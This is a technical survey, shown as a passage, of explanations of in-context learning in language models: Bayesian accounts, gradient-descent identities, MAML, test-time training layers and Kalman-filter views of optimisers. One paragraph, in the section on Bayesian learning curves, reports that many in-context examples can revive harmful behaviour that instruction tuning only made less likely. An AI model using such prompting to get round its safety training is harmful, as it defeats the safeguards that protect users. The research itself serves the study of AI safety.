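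Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but their tests support only the narrower claim that the models failed to treat the sequence as exchangeable. Any model that predicts text one token at a time assigns a probability to every complete sequence, and its predictions are automatically consistent with those probabilities. A Bayesian whose prior came from web pages would have little reason to expect independent draws, and might expect a long list of coin tosses to fall into a pattern or stop. But a user who gives a model independent data wants it to treat them as independent. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which a model fills in the results of missing patients, and the answer shouldn't depend on which patient it fills in first.

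### Learning curves that follow Bayes' rule

The Bayesian account also makes a prediction about averages that doesn't involve order. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived how the probability of a correct answer should rise with the number of examples n. If task m has prior probability ρ_m and gives each correct example the probability P_m, the model should give the next one the probability

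sum over tasks of ρ_m P_m^(n+1), divided by the sum over tasks of ρ_m P_m^n

Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.1 and gives each correct answer a probability of 0.8, while the alternatives give it 0.2. The probability of a correct answer is then 0.26 with no examples, 0.38 after one, 0.58 after two and 0.78 after four. To fit real curves, Arora and colleagues multiply the number of examples, n, by a coefficient K, because some examples are more informative than others. Exact updating on whole examples would give K = 1.

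They trained small GPT-2-style models on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents and fitted this formula and three non-Bayesian formulas to the results. The table gives the error of each fit as a fraction of the average probability.

| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
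| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

All four formulas fit the whole curve almost equally well, so a good fit doesn't favor Bayes' rule over the others. The Bayesian formula was best at the harder task of predicting the rest of the curve from its beginning. The fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five sources of text, as they were in the training data. But K was free to vary, and these models came from a setting designed to suit the Bayesian account.

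The formula was more useful for studying the effects of further training. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only one source, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before it shifted. They also applied the formula to language models with 1 to 405 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made the behaviour harder to learn from examples. If this is right, a prompt with enough examples can bring the behaviour back. In the calculation above, cutting the prior from 0.1 to 0.001 delays the same rise by only three or four examples.

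This evidence shows that Bayes' rule describes the average learning curve well enough to make useful predictions. A gradient method with suitable step sizes could produce a similar curve, but Arora and colleagues did not fit one.

### An exact identity between context and weights

The algebra of Dai and colleagues needs linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an identity that holds for any attention layer, and for other kinds of layer too. In a transformer block, attention passes its output to an MLP whose first operation is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Write A(x) for the attention output when the query x stands alone and A(C, x) for the output when the context C comes before it. Now remove the context and change W by

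ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying the new matrix by A(x) gives W A(x) + W (A(C, x) − A(x)), which is W A(C, x), so the MLP receives what it would have received with the context. ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, and it is the smallest change that has this effect. Dherin and colleagues tested this in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and found that using the original weights with the context and the updated weights without it gave results that agreed to about one part in a million.

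The formula contains A(x), so the change generally depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all queries. How much this difference matters depends on what the block computes. Let W be 2 and A(x) be x, so without examples the block predicts 2x, as in the slope example. Suppose first that the examples lead the block to the posterior mean, and then that it instead copies the label of the nearest example.

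| Query x | Change in W if the block predicts 19x/6 | Change in W if the block copies the nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0 |

The identity holds exactly in both cases, but only in the first does it describe a new slope that would work for every query, because no such slope exists in the second.

Dherin and colleagues then write the effect of reading the context one token at a time as a series of gradient steps. By itself this adds little, as they acknowledge, since any series of changes G₁, G₂ and so on to a matrix can be written this way. For each change G, one defines a loss that is linear in the weights and whose gradient is −G, up to the step size. This loss is derived from the change it is supposed to explain, differs at every token, and has no minimum. The identity also holds for a network with random weights, which learns nothing from its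 context. To show that a model learns by descending a loss, one would have to specify the loss beforehand, for example the squared error on the examples, and show that its gradient predicts the changes.

Dherin and colleagues do this in a limited setting. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, their formula reduces to one gradient step on the squared error, much as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. In small transformers trained on regression, the implicit weight changes also pointed in much the same direction as the gradients from fine-tuning and lowered the test error at a similar rate. They ran these experiments only on regression models, so the results don't show what a language model does.

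They also fitted one matrix to the changes for up to 100 queries, to find a single change that would work for all queries. With enough queries, the matrix worked nearly as well on new ones. But the test was linear regression, where an accurate model needs much the same change for every query, as in the first column of the table.

### Learning from scored examples

A more recent comparison concerns prompts that contain scores instead of correct answers. In Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, a model reads eight of its own earlier outputs for one problem, each with a numerical score, and has to produce a better one. The paper compares this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights by

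(η/N) × sum over outputs of (score − average score) × gradient of the output's log probability

Outputs that scored above the average become more probable and the others less so.

Kaneko and Baldwin first constructed an attention layer that adds up the outputs in proportion to their scores. This matches REINFORCE exactly only if the model is simplified and the average has already been subtracted from the scores, and they call the general relationship a structural analogy. They then tested Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models with between 4 and 70 billion weights. On reading-comprehension and arithmetic problems, the rank correlation between an output's score and the rise in its log probability ranged from 0.49 in the smallest model to 0.74 in the largest. They also took one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and measured the change in each output's log probability. The cosine similarity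 between these changes and the changes from reading the scores was above 0.45 for every model and task.

The models clearly use the scores. When Kaneko and Baldwin erased the activations at the score tokens in the later layers, the correlation dropped sharply. But the similarity to REINFORCE is less specific than it sounds, because the comparison covers only eight numbers at a time, and any method that favours high-scoring outputs will change them in roughly the same direction. This includes a Bayesian method that uses the scores to infer what kind of output the prompt requires. Deutch and colleagues used untrained networks to show how much similarity can arise without any learned algorithm. A fair test here needs to include an untrained network and a learner that follows the scores by some other rule.

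### Copying and task vectors

Two other explanations start from components found inside language models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predict whatever followed it. Dai and colleagues cite Olsson's team as concluding that these heads drive in-context learning. If the query in the slope example is x = 1 again, such a head would copy the earlier label, 5, whereas the exact posterior mean is 3.17. Copying works well when prompts contain repetition, and some induction heads match abstract patterns as well as identical tokens. But copying doesn't explain how a network could predict 9.5 at x = 3, where there is no earlier label to copy.

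The other explanation is that a model compresses the examples into a single vector, called a task vector or function vector, which then steers its processing of the query. Deutch and colleagues cite two 2023 papers that proposed this, one by Roee Hendel and colleagues and one by Eric Todd and colleagues. The explanation suits tasks the model already knows, such as translating a word, where the examples only have to indicate which task is wanted. The identity of Dherin and colleagues contains a counterpart to this vector. Most transformer blocks add their input back to their output, and for these blocks the exact replacement for the context includes an added vector as well as the change to W.

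A task vector may be compatible with either of the other two accounts, since it could hold a summary of the posterior over known tasks or the result of gradient steps on a small internal model. Finding the vector shows where the model stores what it has learned from the examples, but the gradient and Bayesian accounts disagree about how the vector gets its value. Researchers could investigate this by changing a single label in the prompt and measuring how far the vector moves. Under the Bayesian account, the same change should have less effect when the model has already read many consistent examples. The effect of a fixed-size gradient step on that one example would not shrink in this way, although the effect of a step that averages over all the examples would.

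## Gradient steps and context compared and combined (from 2021)

A language model may adapt better or worse by reading examples than by taking gradient steps on them. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with a memory network in 2017, but the two methods used different splits of the data. A fairer test gives both methods the same network, the same training tasks and the same examples.

### In-context tuning and MAML on text tasks

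In *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on pretrained language models. In-context tuning trains a model on many tasks in the format used at test time. Each input contains an instruction, a few labelled examples and a query, and the loss is the log loss on the query's label. On a new task, the weights stay fixed. The MAML version instead takes gradient steps on the examples, and uses the first-order approximation in its outer loop. Both methods are trained to minimise query loss after adaptation, so they differ mainly in the inner loop.

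The tasks came from two collections, LAMA and BinaryClfs. LAMA has 29 factual relations, and the model must name the missing entity from a vocabulary of 21,000 words. BinaryClfs has 204 yes-or-no text classification tasks, 73 of them for testing. The LAMA scores are the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer is correct. The BinaryClfs scores measure how reliably the model ranks a "yes" text above a "no" text, and guessing would score 50. Every method except the one in the first row had five examples of the new task.

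| Method | LAMA, BERT-Base | LAMA, BERT-Large | BinaryClfs, GPT-2 Medium | BinaryClfs, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on instructions, no examples | 14.6 | 18.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| Original model, examples in context | 14.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MAML | 16.9 | 21.4 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Training on instructions, then fine-tuning on the examples | 20.0 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning | 19.6 | 24.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

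In-context tuning beat MAML in every comparison. With GPT-2 Large, MAML did worse with five examples than the instruction-trained model did with none. Chen and colleagues attribute in-context tuning's advantage to pretrained models being good at matching patterns in their input. But the method in the fourth row also adapts by gradient descent, and it scores within 0.4 points of in-context tuning in every column, so the problem seems to be MAML's training rather than gradient steps in general. Chen and colleagues note that this nested training is unstable and sensitive to its settings.

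The experiments used at most five examples and models with at most 900 million weights. On LAMA, the largest model scored 28.8 with in-context tuning and 27.0 with the fine-tuning method. Sewon Min and colleagues, working at the same time with 16 examples, found that the fine-tuning method did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that more examples may favour gradient methods.

In-context tuning also reduced the variance in accuracy due to the order of the examples, by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs. Much of a language model's sensitivity to order therefore probably comes from its pretraining text and isn't inherent in learning from context. When training presents the examples in random order, order carries no information, and a model that minimises its log loss should learn to ignore it.

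### Exploring a new environment

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine what data it gets, so keeping track of what it doesn't know matters more. Suppose a reward lies in one of four corners, each equally probable. An agent that finds the first corner empty should raise the probability of each of the others from 1/4 to 1/3 and try one of them. A recurrent agent such as RL² can do this mid-episode because its state changes at every step. MAML's agent first completes whole episodes with its initial policy, then takes a gradient step that weights each action by the reward that followed. If no episode reached the goal, every reward is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the agent learns nothing from the empty corner.

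*MAME* (2019) includes a navigation task of this kind, on which the standard MAML baselines made little progress. ProMP, a MAML variant that takes more account of exploration, reached the best performance, but less steadily than the paper's own method. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes changing the training objective. Its version of RL² counts the rewards from designated exploratory episodes as zero, so those episodes matter only through their effect on rewards in later ones.

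*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) made the uncertainty explicit. Its recurrent network outputs a mean and a variance for a short vector that describes the task, and the policy receives both. Training penalises each new distribution for moving away from the previous one, so the old posterior acts as the prior for the next step, as in a Bayesian filter. In a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal, the agent searched the cells it had not yet ruled out. From the third episode, it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. An exact Bayes-optimal agent reached this level from the second episode, while an agent that repeatedly guessed one possible goal and walked straight there needed six episodes.

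On four simulated running and walking problems, only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. Two MAML variants, ProMP and E-MAML, needed far more interaction. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that the MAML variants were not designed to do well in a first episode, so the result mostly reflects different aims. Hoppmann and Scholz add that nobody has shown variBAD to be Bayes-optimal on more complex families of tasks.

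MAML's disadvantage disappears when the test tasks are of a new kind. In the Meta-World benchmark, a simulated robot arm handles objects. The ML10 version trains on ten kinds of task and tests on five others, and ML45 trains on 45. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference between MAML and RL² on either version when both methods use the benchmark's newer reward function. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods by their success on the ML10 test tasks over the course of training. MAML had the best average rank, 2.25, compared with 3.10 for RL² and 3.94 for variBAD. However, ML10 has only five test tasks, and RL² was clearly better than MAML at one of them, opening a drawer.

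*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a plausible reason. MAML's inner loop is a general learning algorithm that, under certain conditions, can learn a task from outside the training distribution. RL² approximates the best policy for the training distribution, which may be poor on tasks outside it.

### What language models generalise from each

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put training documents in the context of a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, or fine-tuned it on them, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They then tested the model on conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

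One test used descriptions of invented celebrities. The training text gave each name before its description, and the test gave a description and asked the model to choose from four names. With the whole dataset in context, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names that had appeared as answers during training, so this score reflects a strong bias as well as missing knowledge.

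The gap was smaller on comparisons between nonsense words, where the model was given "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested on the reverse comparison. Context was much better for syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues also wrote 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of 110 categories. Context was again better overall, but neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the articles. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because longer contexts caused interference.

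Fine-tuning lowers the loss on sentences as they are worded, and nobody had trained Gemini's weights so that a gradient step on one sentence would also teach its reversal. A MAML-style outer loop could in principle train them this way, with original sentences as the support set and reversed ones as the query set. Lampinen and colleagues used a simpler method, in which a model worked out reversals and other consequences in context and these were added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did much better and in many cases outperformed learning from context. They tested only one model, and the nonsense words may have made the tasks harder than realistic ones.

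### What decides the choice

| | Gradient steps on the weights | Examples in context |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new task | A short training run, after which the examples are no longer needed | No training, but the model attends to the examples for every query |
| How long the adaptation lasts | Until the weights change again | As long as the examples stay in the context |
| More data than the context holds | More gradient steps | Some data must be left out or summarised |
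| Tasks unlike those in training | Further steps can still help, but may overfit | Depends on what training taught the network to do with examples |
| Uncertainty | None in plain MAML, uneven in its Bayesian variants | Can be nearly exact on familiar tasks, unreliable on others |

Context is usually the better choice for a handful of examples and a few queries, especially if the answer requires combining facts. For a large dataset that will serve many queries, attending to the data each time soon takes more total compute than training on it. But fine-tuning, unlike context, risks damaging what the model already knew. Methods that use both have become common since 2024.

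### Gradient steps on examples that stay in the prompt

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights by gradient steps while the model is in use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule and must produce the output for a new grid.

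The method makes training data from the puzzle's own examples. It leaves out one pair at a time, puts the others in the prompt, and trains the model to predict the missing output. In the slope example, this would mean predicting the 6 with (1, 5) in the prompt, then the 5 with (2, 6). Rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the grids provide more data. For each puzzle, the gradient steps change only a new LoRA adapter, a product of two thin matrices added to a frozen weight matrix. The adapted model then answers the real query with all the examples in its prompt.

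On 80 puzzles, this raised a one-billion-weight model from 5% to 29% correct. The model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the transformed copies than with the full method, 11 fewer when it trained on each pair separately with no other examples in the prompt, and 7 fewer when all puzzles shared one adapter. On all 400 puzzles, an eight-billion-weight model went from 18.3% to 47.1%, but part of that gain came from voting over transformed versions of each puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 82.8% on the same set, so puzzle-specific training is not the only way to get a good score.

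BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because transformations and voting could not be used on it. The model had ten examples of each task.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9 |
| Examples in context | 50.5 |
| Gradient steps on separate pairs | 51.5 |
| Gradient steps on leave-one-out prompts | 57.8 |

Gradient steps on separate pairs barely improved on the prompt alone. The larger gain came from training the model to use these examples in context, so the steps complement in-context learning rather than replace it. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on some tasks, such as matching brackets, but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating Boolean expressions. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that gradient steps help less with step-by-step calculation than with recognising a pattern.

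The method uses MAML's inner loop without its outer loop. The ARC models were first trained on synthetic puzzles, but that training did not optimize their initial weights for performance after these gradient steps.

### Layers whose state is a small model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built gradient steps into the architecture. In a test-time training (TTT) layer, the recurrent state consists of the weights W of a small model f, and reading a token trains that model. The layer turns each token into a key k, a value v and a query q, then computes

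W ← W − η × gradient of ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

output = f(q; W)

The inner model learns to predict values from keys, so the layer needs no labels. The outer loop is ordinary next-token training of the whole network. It learns how to produce the keys, values and queries, as well as the inner model's starting weights and its step size, which can differ from token to token.

In the slope example, the key is x, the value is y, and W starts at 2. With steps of 1/6 on half the squared error, as before, W ends at 2.83 and a query at x = 3 gives 8.5. If the layer instead computes both gradients at the starting weights, the output is 9.5, the same as after MAML's single step.

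Starting from W = 0 and computing every gradient at W = 0 gives linear attention, because the prediction errors are then the values and W becomes a sum of products of values and keys. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in a network with 125 million weights, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token (lower is better).

| Version, with each change added to the last | Perplexity |
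|---|---|
| One batch gradient step from zero, the same as linear attention | 15.23 |
| Learned starting weights | 15.27 |
| Normalisation and a skip connection in the inner model | 14.05 |
| Gradients taken at updated weights every 16 tokens | 12.35 |
| Learned step size | 11.99 |
| The surrounding architecture of Mamba, a recurrent model | 11.09 |

MAML's central idea is to learn the starting weights, but here this did not improve perplexity on its own. The later versions needed learned starting weights to train stably. The largest improvement came from taking many successive gradient steps instead of one.

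In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, TTT layers with a linear inner model did about as well as a transformer and Mamba on contexts of 2,000 tokens, and better than Mamba at 8,000. They kept improving as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped improving at about 16,000. A two-layer inner model made better use of long contexts, but moving its larger state in and out of memory slowed it down.

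### Training a language model while it reads

The inner loss in a TTT layer is only indirectly related to predicting text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) replaced that loss with next-token prediction. Their method, TTT-E2E, uses a transformer with sliding-window attention. Each token can attend only to the most recent 8,000 or so tokens, so the model has to store anything earlier in its weights.

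The model reads a text in batches of b = 1K tokens. For batch i, the inner loop does the following:

1. It predicts every token in the batch with the current weights W_(i−1) and computes each token's log loss ℓ_t.
2. It averages the gradients of these losses and takes one step: W_i = W_(i−1) − (η/b) × sum over the batch of ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1)).
3. It moves to the next batch with the weights W_i.

The gradient steps change only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. Updating attention, embedding or normalisation layers made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

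During training, the outer loop treats each text as if it were a test text and minimises

L(W₀) = (1/T) × sum over batches i, and over tokens t in batch i, of ℓ_t(W_(i−1))

where T is the number of tokens. The gradient of L passes back through all the inner steps.

Like MAML, TTT-E2E trains its initial weights for test-time gradient steps, using the full meta-gradient rather than the first-order approximation. Tandon and colleagues cite MAML as perhaps their method's closest relative in meta-learning. TTT-E2E differs in treating each text as a task and using each batch first as a query set, to test the weights adapted to the earlier text, and then as a support set, for the next gradient step. Its objective also includes the loss on the first batch before any adaptation, which MAML's leaves out.

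L is the average log loss of each token given the earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues showed that Bayesian prediction is optimal for this kind of objective. How close TTT-E2E can get to that optimum depends on what it can store in its weights with one gradient step per batch.

Tandon and colleagues isolated the effect of the outer loop in a small experiment. They removed attention, so the network received only the current token and could store information about earlier tokens only through gradient steps after each one. With ordinary pretraining, these steps helped only slightly. When the outer loop had prepared the weights for them, the network predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention over contexts of 128 tokens. The initial weights mattered more than in Sun and colleagues' test, probably because the updated layers are a main part of the network and not a separate memory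 with its own learned task.

### How well TTT-E2E works

The largest models had three billion weights and were trained on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention at context lengths from 8K to 128K tokens, and the gap did not shrink as the context grew. Two recurrent architectures, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse than full attention at longer contexts. TTT-E2E also processed a 128K context 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because its compute per token doesn't depend on context length.

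In a 24-layer model with 760 million weights, updating six or twelve layers provided enough storage to keep pace with full attention on longer contexts, but updating one or three did not.

Most of the advantage over full attention came from early tokens, including the first 1K, which come before any gradient step, so adaptation does not account for all of the lower loss. Tandon and colleagues' explanation is that the initial weights need to be good only for the next batch, since later steps will adapt them to the rest, while fixed weights have to work for the whole text.

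The method is very poor at recalling details. In one test, the model had to retrieve a pass-key hidden somewhere in a long text.

| Context length | Share of the text inside the attention window | Recall, TTT-E2E | Recall, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32K | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64K | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128K | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E's recall nearly equals the share of the text that its attention could still reach, so the gradient steps stored almost none of the pass-keys. This follows from the inner loss, because one irrelevant string adds little to the average loss over a thousand tokens, and remembering it rarely helps predict the tokens that follow.

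TTT-E2E also trained 3.4 times slower than full attention at a context length of 8K, where most pretraining takes place, although it trained 1.2 times faster at 128K. Tandon and colleagues suggested starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer, but did not test this.

When the model generates text, it also takes a gradient step after every 1K tokens of its own output. If it samples from its predicted probabilities, the gradient of the log loss averages to zero over the tokens it might have drawn. These steps therefore add no information on average, just as a Bayesian learner gains none from data it generated itself. The steps didn't visibly harm the text in a small test, in which another language model assigned higher probability to TTT-E2E's continuations than to those of the full-attention model.

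### Successors in 2026

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also uses next-token prediction as the inner objective, but tries to avoid sending its full gradient through every adapted layer, which would add computation and prevent the model from processing chunks of text in parallel.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) is closer to MAML. A model first writes several attempts at a problem, then trains a LoRA adapter on them for a few gradient steps, and the adapted model writes the final solution. The outer loop trains the initial weights so that this solution is good. The attempts serve as the support set and the final solution as the query. The paper argues that language models retrieve knowledge more reliably from their weights than from distant parts of their context. The pass-key results suggest the opposite, but a pass-key is a single irrelevant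 string, whereas several attempts at one problem have much in common.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) puts TTT layers inside a reinforcement learning agent that also attends to summaries of its earlier episodes. On ML10 and ML45, the agent succeeded on more than half of its attempts at kinds of task it had never trained on, well ahead of baselines including MAML and RL². Najar and colleagues attribute this partly to the gradient updates, but switching them off made little difference on ML10, so most of the improvement there must come from other parts of the design or training.

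The updates mattered when the agent had to discover something by acting. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, performance dropped sharply without them. When the agent had to push an object to a hidden target, the version with updates did much better in the first episode, and the version without them had not caught up after 25 episodes.

MAML's policy gradient does worst when the agent receives no reward, because it weights each action by reward. A test-time training (TTT) layer also takes gradient steps, but it learns at every step to predict its own value vectors from its key vectors. An agent with TTT layers can therefore remember that a corridor was empty, even though it received no reward there.

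### Weights or activations?

TTT layers make it hard to say whether a network adapts through its weights or its activations. W is a set of weights updated by gradient steps on a loss, but it is also a recurrent state that the network computes from the current input and resets before the next sequence. The reset doesn't distinguish W from MAML's adapted weights, which are also temporary.

With a linear inner model, the layer can leave W unchanged and add the effect of the gradient steps directly to the output, without computing the updated weights. The attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed does this. Sun and colleagues use a version of this calculation within each batch of 16 tokens. It gives the same outputs as updating the weights after each token, but makes training more than five times as fast on their hardware. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues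 (2026) prove a related equivalence between adapting parameters to a context and using the context implicitly. With squared loss, fixed features and a linear output layer, both are the same kernel ridge regression.

A more useful comparison is how many numbers change, how long the changes last and how far back the gradient passes. In a TTT layer the gradient stays within the layer, much as in the layer-by-layer version of gradient descent that Deutch and colleagues compared with in-context learning. In TTT-E2E the gradient passes back through the last quarter of the network, and the 760-million-weight model changes 88 million numbers. This makes TTT-E2E much closer to ordinary fine-tuning.

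Both methods produce a single set of weights, a point estimate. The step size may depend on the current token, but neither method keeps a covariance that would determine how much the next observation should count.

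## Gradient steps as a limiting case of Bayesian filtering (from 2018)

A test-time training layer takes gradient steps as it processes its input, but it has no covariance to set their size. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter's update is also a gradient step, with the posterior covariance as the step size. A filter whose covariance never changes behaves much like gradient descent with a fixed step. The conditions that make this a good approximation are easy to get wrong, and a 2026 paper that applies the idea to language models reverses them.

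### The Kalman filter for several weights

The four-line filter for a single slope extends to any number of weights. Let w be a vector of weights with mean m and covariance P. The diagonal of P holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries show how errors in two weights go together. Between observations, w may change to Aw plus Gaussian drift with covariance Q. Each observation is y = Cw plus Gaussian noise with covariance R. The filter first allows for the change,

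m⁻ = Am

P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q

and then uses the observation:

S = CP⁻Cᵀ + R

K = P⁻CᵀS⁻¹

new m = m⁻ + K(y − Cm⁻)

new P = (I − KC)P⁻

The weights of a fixed task don't drift, so A is the identity, Q is zero and the first two lines change nothing.

Adding an intercept a to the lines in the slope example, so that y = a + wx + noise, shows what the off-diagonal entries do. Initially, a and w are independent, each with variance 1. For an observation at x = 2, C is (1, 2), S is 6 and the gain is (1/6, 1/3). The variances fall to 5/6 for the intercept and 1/3 for the slope, and the covariance between them becomes −1/3, so if the intercept is higher than estimated, the slope is probably lower. If a second observation, at x = 0, is 1 above its prediction, the filter raises the intercept by 5/11 and lowers the slope by 2/11. An ordinary gradient step on that observation can't change the slope, because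 the slope's part of the gradient contains a factor of x, which is 0 here.

### The posterior covariance is the step size

The link to gradient descent takes three lines of algebra. The definition of the gain means that KS = P⁻Cᵀ. Writing out S and moving one term across gives

KR = (I − KC)P⁻Cᵀ = (new P)Cᵀ

so K = (new P)CᵀR⁻¹. The loss on the new observation, as a negative log-likelihood, is ½(y − Cm)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Cm), and its gradient at m⁻ is −CᵀR⁻¹(y − Cm⁻). The update of the mean is therefore

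new m = m⁻ − (new P) × gradient of the loss at m⁻

For a linear-Gaussian task, the posterior mean is exactly one gradient step from the prior mean, preconditioned by the posterior covariance, whether the update uses one observation or a whole support set. One step is enough because the loss and the negative log prior sum to a quadratic whose inverse curvature is the posterior covariance. The step uses only the gradient of the loss because the gradient of the log prior is zero at the prior mean.

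In the slope example, the posterior variance after both points is 1/6, which is why α = 1/6 was the best step size for MAML on those two points. The correct step size is 1/2 for the first point alone, 1/5 for the second alone, and 1/15 after a third point at x = 3. MAML uses the same α in all these cases. With many weights, this fixed α replaces a matrix that should shrink with every observation, fastest in the directions that the inputs cover.

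### Natural gradient descent as a Kalman filter

Neural networks aren't linear in their weights. The extended Kalman filter handles this by replacing C with the derivative of the network's prediction with respect to the weights, recomputed at the current mean. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proved that the filter's update is still exactly a gradient step preconditioned by the new covariance. The result covers Gaussian outputs, class probabilities and other outputs from the same broad family of distributions.

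The paper's main theorem is that the filter is equivalent to natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998. A natural gradient step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix J, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. As a result, the step doesn't depend on the weights' units. Ollivier's online version updates J as a running average and then takes a step of size η. If η and the averaging rate are both 1/(t + 1) at observation t, its estimates match those of the extended Kalman filter at every step. The filter's covariance matrix P is then related to J by J = P⁻¹/(t + 1).

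We can check this with the slope example. With noise variance 1, the Fisher information of an observation is x². J starts at 1, the prior precision. After the first point, J is the average of 1 and 1, so the step is 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2. After the second, J is (2 × 1 + 4)/3 = 2, so the step is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Both steps equal the filter's posterior variances after the same points.

A constant learning rate also corresponds exactly to a filter with fading memory. Before each new observation, the filter multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier ones by a factor below 1, which is the same as inflating P. If the learning rate is 0.1, the factor is 0.9, and after 20 observations the prior has 12% of its original weight. When every x in the slope example is 1, J stays at 1 and natural gradient descent is the same as plain gradient descent. Taking a fixed step on each point in turn is then Bayesian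 filtering with a variance that never falls, because the filter discounts old data as fast as it takes in new data. This suits a slope that drifts, but it discounts data that would still be useful if the slope were fixed. Ollivier shows that a steady pull back towards the prior mean, with a matching addition to the Fisher matrix, can preserve the prior's influence.

The two algorithms are exactly equivalent, but for a nonlinear model the extended Kalman filter only approximates the posterior. Ollivier also points out that a rate of 1/t is often far too slow when the starting point is poor. The number of entries in the covariance matrix is the square of the number of weights, so a large network needs a drastic approximation of it. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019) extends the natural-gradient interpretation to systems whose state changes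 with time.

### Standard optimisers as filters

The approximation that needs the least computation keeps one variance per weight and ignores the correlations between weights. In *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, Aitchison (2018) argued that a filter tracking a single weight then has a drifting target, even when the data come from a fixed source, because the best value of that weight depends on the other weights, which change during training. Aitchison models this as random drift with variance η² per step and uses the gradients as the observations. Each weight then moves by its gradient times its posterior variance, so the variance again acts as the learning rate.

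The variance v of a weight settles where gains and losses of precision balance. A gradient g adds about g² to the precision. Drift of variance η² removes about η²/v². Setting the two equal gives

v = η / |g|

or, with the squared gradient averaged over time, η divided by the root mean square of the gradient. This is the step size in Adam, the most widely used adaptive optimiser. Fading memory increases the variance by a fixed percentage instead, which removes precision in proportion to 1/v. The balance then gives a step proportional to 1/g², without the root. Earlier Bayesian derivations, including the one based on Ollivier's equivalence, had produced this version, which doesn't match Adam.

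When the gradients carry little information, the variance stays near its prior value. The step size is then constant, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Typical settings imply a prior variance of about 0.001, close to what standard initialisation schemes would use for a unit with about 900 inputs.

Aitchison's optimiser, AdaBayes, moves between the two regimes automatically. In tests with two network architectures on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one of its two versions was always the best adaptive method, although SGD did better in some comparisons. The figures are the lowest test errors that each optimiser reached, so they make all of the optimisers look somewhat better than they are. The experiments covered ordinary training, not adaptation to a new task, but the analysis of when a constant step is appropriate applies to both.

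### A filter on a language model's adaptation

Kiruluta (2026), in *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning*, proposes Bayesian filtering as a theory of how language models adapt while in use. The pretrained weights θ₀ stay fixed, and the weights in effect at token t are

θ_t = θ₀ + Bx_t

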